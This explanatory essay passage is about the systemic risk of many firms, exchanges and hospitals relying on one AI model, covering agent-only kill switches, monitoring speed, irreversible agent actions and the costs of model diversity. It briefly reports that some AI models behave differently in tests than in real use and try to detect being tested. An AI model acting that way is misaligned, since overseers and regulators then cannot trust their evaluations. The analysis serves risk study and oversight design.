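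A kill switch that stops only the AI agents, rather than all trading, can make a crash worse. Suppose the price falls 1% for every 10,000 shares of net selling. Agents are selling 20,000 more shares than they buy, and people 30,000 more, so the price falls 5%. But the agents also supply 60% of the waiting buy orders. If the exchange switches off only the agents, their selling stops, but those buy orders disappear too. The price now falls 1% for every 4,000 shares, so the people's sales alone push it down 7.5%. Pausing all trading would avoid this but could disrupt other markets.

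To switch off only the agents running on a faulty model, an exchange would also need firms to label each order with the model and version that generated it.

The same problem arises outside markets. A hospital that turns off a faulty triage agent needs staff who can take over at once, and if many hospitals use the same agent, they will all need extra staff on the same day. In discussing cyberattacks, Breeden asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to take over one another's basic functions. Firms that rely on agents could prepare for losing a model in either of these ways.

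Checks on shared data work best if the sources are independent. Suppose an agent acts only when two newsfeeds agree, and each feed carries a false report once in 1,000 stories. If their errors are independent, the agent will act on a false report once in a million stories. If the second feed copies half its stories from the first, that rises to about once in 2,000. The data that safeguards rely on needs such checks too, as the outdated index prices of August 2015 showed.

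Using a variety of models helps if the mistake comes from one model. In Kohli's simulations, varied settings and slower trading worked better than using a variety of models when many agents followed automatic selling rules.

To help decide which of these remedies they need, regulators could audit agents across firms by putting them through the same simulated crash and comparing their trades. In April 2026 the Bank of England told lawmakers that it was running simulations that would focus on herding (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). The Bank is working on methods with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements. Breeden noted that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, which is a weakness of any such test. Traditional trading programs can also fail in conditions that a test left out, but they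 don't try to work out whether they are being tested.

### When does monitoring come too late?

Monitoring can stop a failure only if it detects the problem and responds before the damage is done. Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve system, give the example of a trading agent whose borrowing is drifting towards its limit and will reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor needs about 35 readings to be confident that something is wrong. It can collect them in 3.5 seconds if it checks ten times a second, but if it checks every 30 seconds, it needs more than 17 minutes, and the agent will reach its limit long before then.

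Some harmful actions leave no time at all. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database in a single step, an alarm afterwards won't bring it back. Nagaraj and Lee represent such actions with a hazard rate, Λ, the average number of irreversible disasters per year. The chance of at least one in T years is then:

Chance of disaster = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of one disaster in 50 years, the chance of at least one over ten years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. The formula doesn't depend on how many monitors there are or how often they check. The economists conclude that when the harm is irreversible, monitoring can't remove the risk that a shared model creates. They recommend limiting dependence on any one model in advance, or making dangerous actions unavailable to the agents.

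The conclusion follows almost directly from two assumptions. The first is that the harmful action takes no time, so nobody can interrupt it. The second is that its rate depends only on the agent's permissions, so no review or intervention while the agent is running can change it. If a reviewer could block three quarters of these actions, the rate in the example would drop to one in 200 years and the ten-year chance to about 5%.

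Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result weakens if review can block the action or if there is a delay before it becomes final. They count a compulsory delay as prevention rather than monitoring, so part of the disagreement is about words. A bank that holds large payments for an hour and has someone check them is relying on both the delay and the check. All the numbers in their paper are illustrative, so it doesn't show how common uninterruptible actions are.

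Flash crashes fit these assumptions only partly. Much of the damage can be reversed, but an investor whose stop-loss order sold at the bottom may never get the money back. The economists' argument applies better to an agent that can wipe a database or misdirect a payment that nobody can recall. The remedy is to remove the agent's permission to take such actions, for example by giving a coding agent read-only access to live data, and this works whether or not the agents share a model.

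Limits on individual agents aren't always enough, because many small actions can add up. If an exchange limits each agent to selling 1,000 shares a minute, 1,000 agents can still sell a million a minute. Nagaraj and Lee therefore suggest a hard limit on trading agents' combined orders. That would require an exchange or regulator to track the total across firms, and agents might race to sell before the limit was reached.

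In Nagaraj and Lee's theory, using a variety of models is not always enough to prevent correlated failure either. Suppose each agent would sell 1,000 shares on its own judgement, and adds a fraction of what the average agent sells. If the fraction is 0.2, the average settles at 1,000/(1 − 0.2), or 1,250 shares. If agents defer to one another more in a crisis and the fraction rises to 0.8, the average rises to 5,000, even if every agent runs on a different model. Nagaraj and Lee note that no experiment has yet tested whether agents do defer to one another more under stress.

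The variance formula for correlated errors also applies to monitors that all run on one model, so adding more copies soon stops helping.

### What would a variety of models cost?

Suppose many firms use the best available model, whose errors have a variance of 0.5, and any two firms' errors have a correlation of 0.8. However many firms there are, the variance of their average error can't fall below 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40. Half of them now switch to another model. Errors have the same correlation of 0.8 between firms on the same model, but only 0.3 between firms on different ones. The result depends on how good the other model is:

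| Error variance of the other model | Lowest variance of the average error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (equally good) | 0.28 |
| 0.6 (slightly worse) | 0.30 |
| 1.0 (much worse) | 0.41 |

If the other model is only slightly worse, the group's shared error shrinks by about a quarter. If it is much worse, the switch makes the group slightly less accurate, and half the firms have given up a better model without any benefit. These numbers are invented, but a rule that simply required several suppliers could make things worse in this way. Variety can also harm people who gain nothing from it. A patient whose hospital uses a weaker triage model is more likely to get a wrong diagnosis, even if hospitals become less likely to all make the same mistake.

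Even when variety is worthwhile, a single firm has little reason to provide it. A firm that switches to the slightly worse model suffers all the extra errors, while the benefit of a more varied market goes mostly to others. The employers in Kleinberg and Raghavan's paper faced a similar problem, since each did better with the shared algorithm whatever its rival chose.

Nagaraj and Lee find the same gap in spending on prevention. In their model, each firm protects itself against damage that could come back to it, but ignores the damage it could pass on to others. The firms with the most connections therefore underinvest the most. An agreement among the firms on a better outcome wouldn't help, because each already does what is best for itself, whatever the others do. In an illustrative network of 200 firms, compulsory minimum levels of prevention reduced expected harm by 39%.

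They propose limits on how many financial firms may depend on one model, or charges that rise with that dependence. They also want regulators to supervise the developers of widely used models as critical suppliers, which they say no financial regulator yet does. A charge would let a firm keep the best model where accuracy matters most and use another elsewhere. But setting the charge fairly would require knowing how often the models fail together, which can't be learned by counting suppliers.
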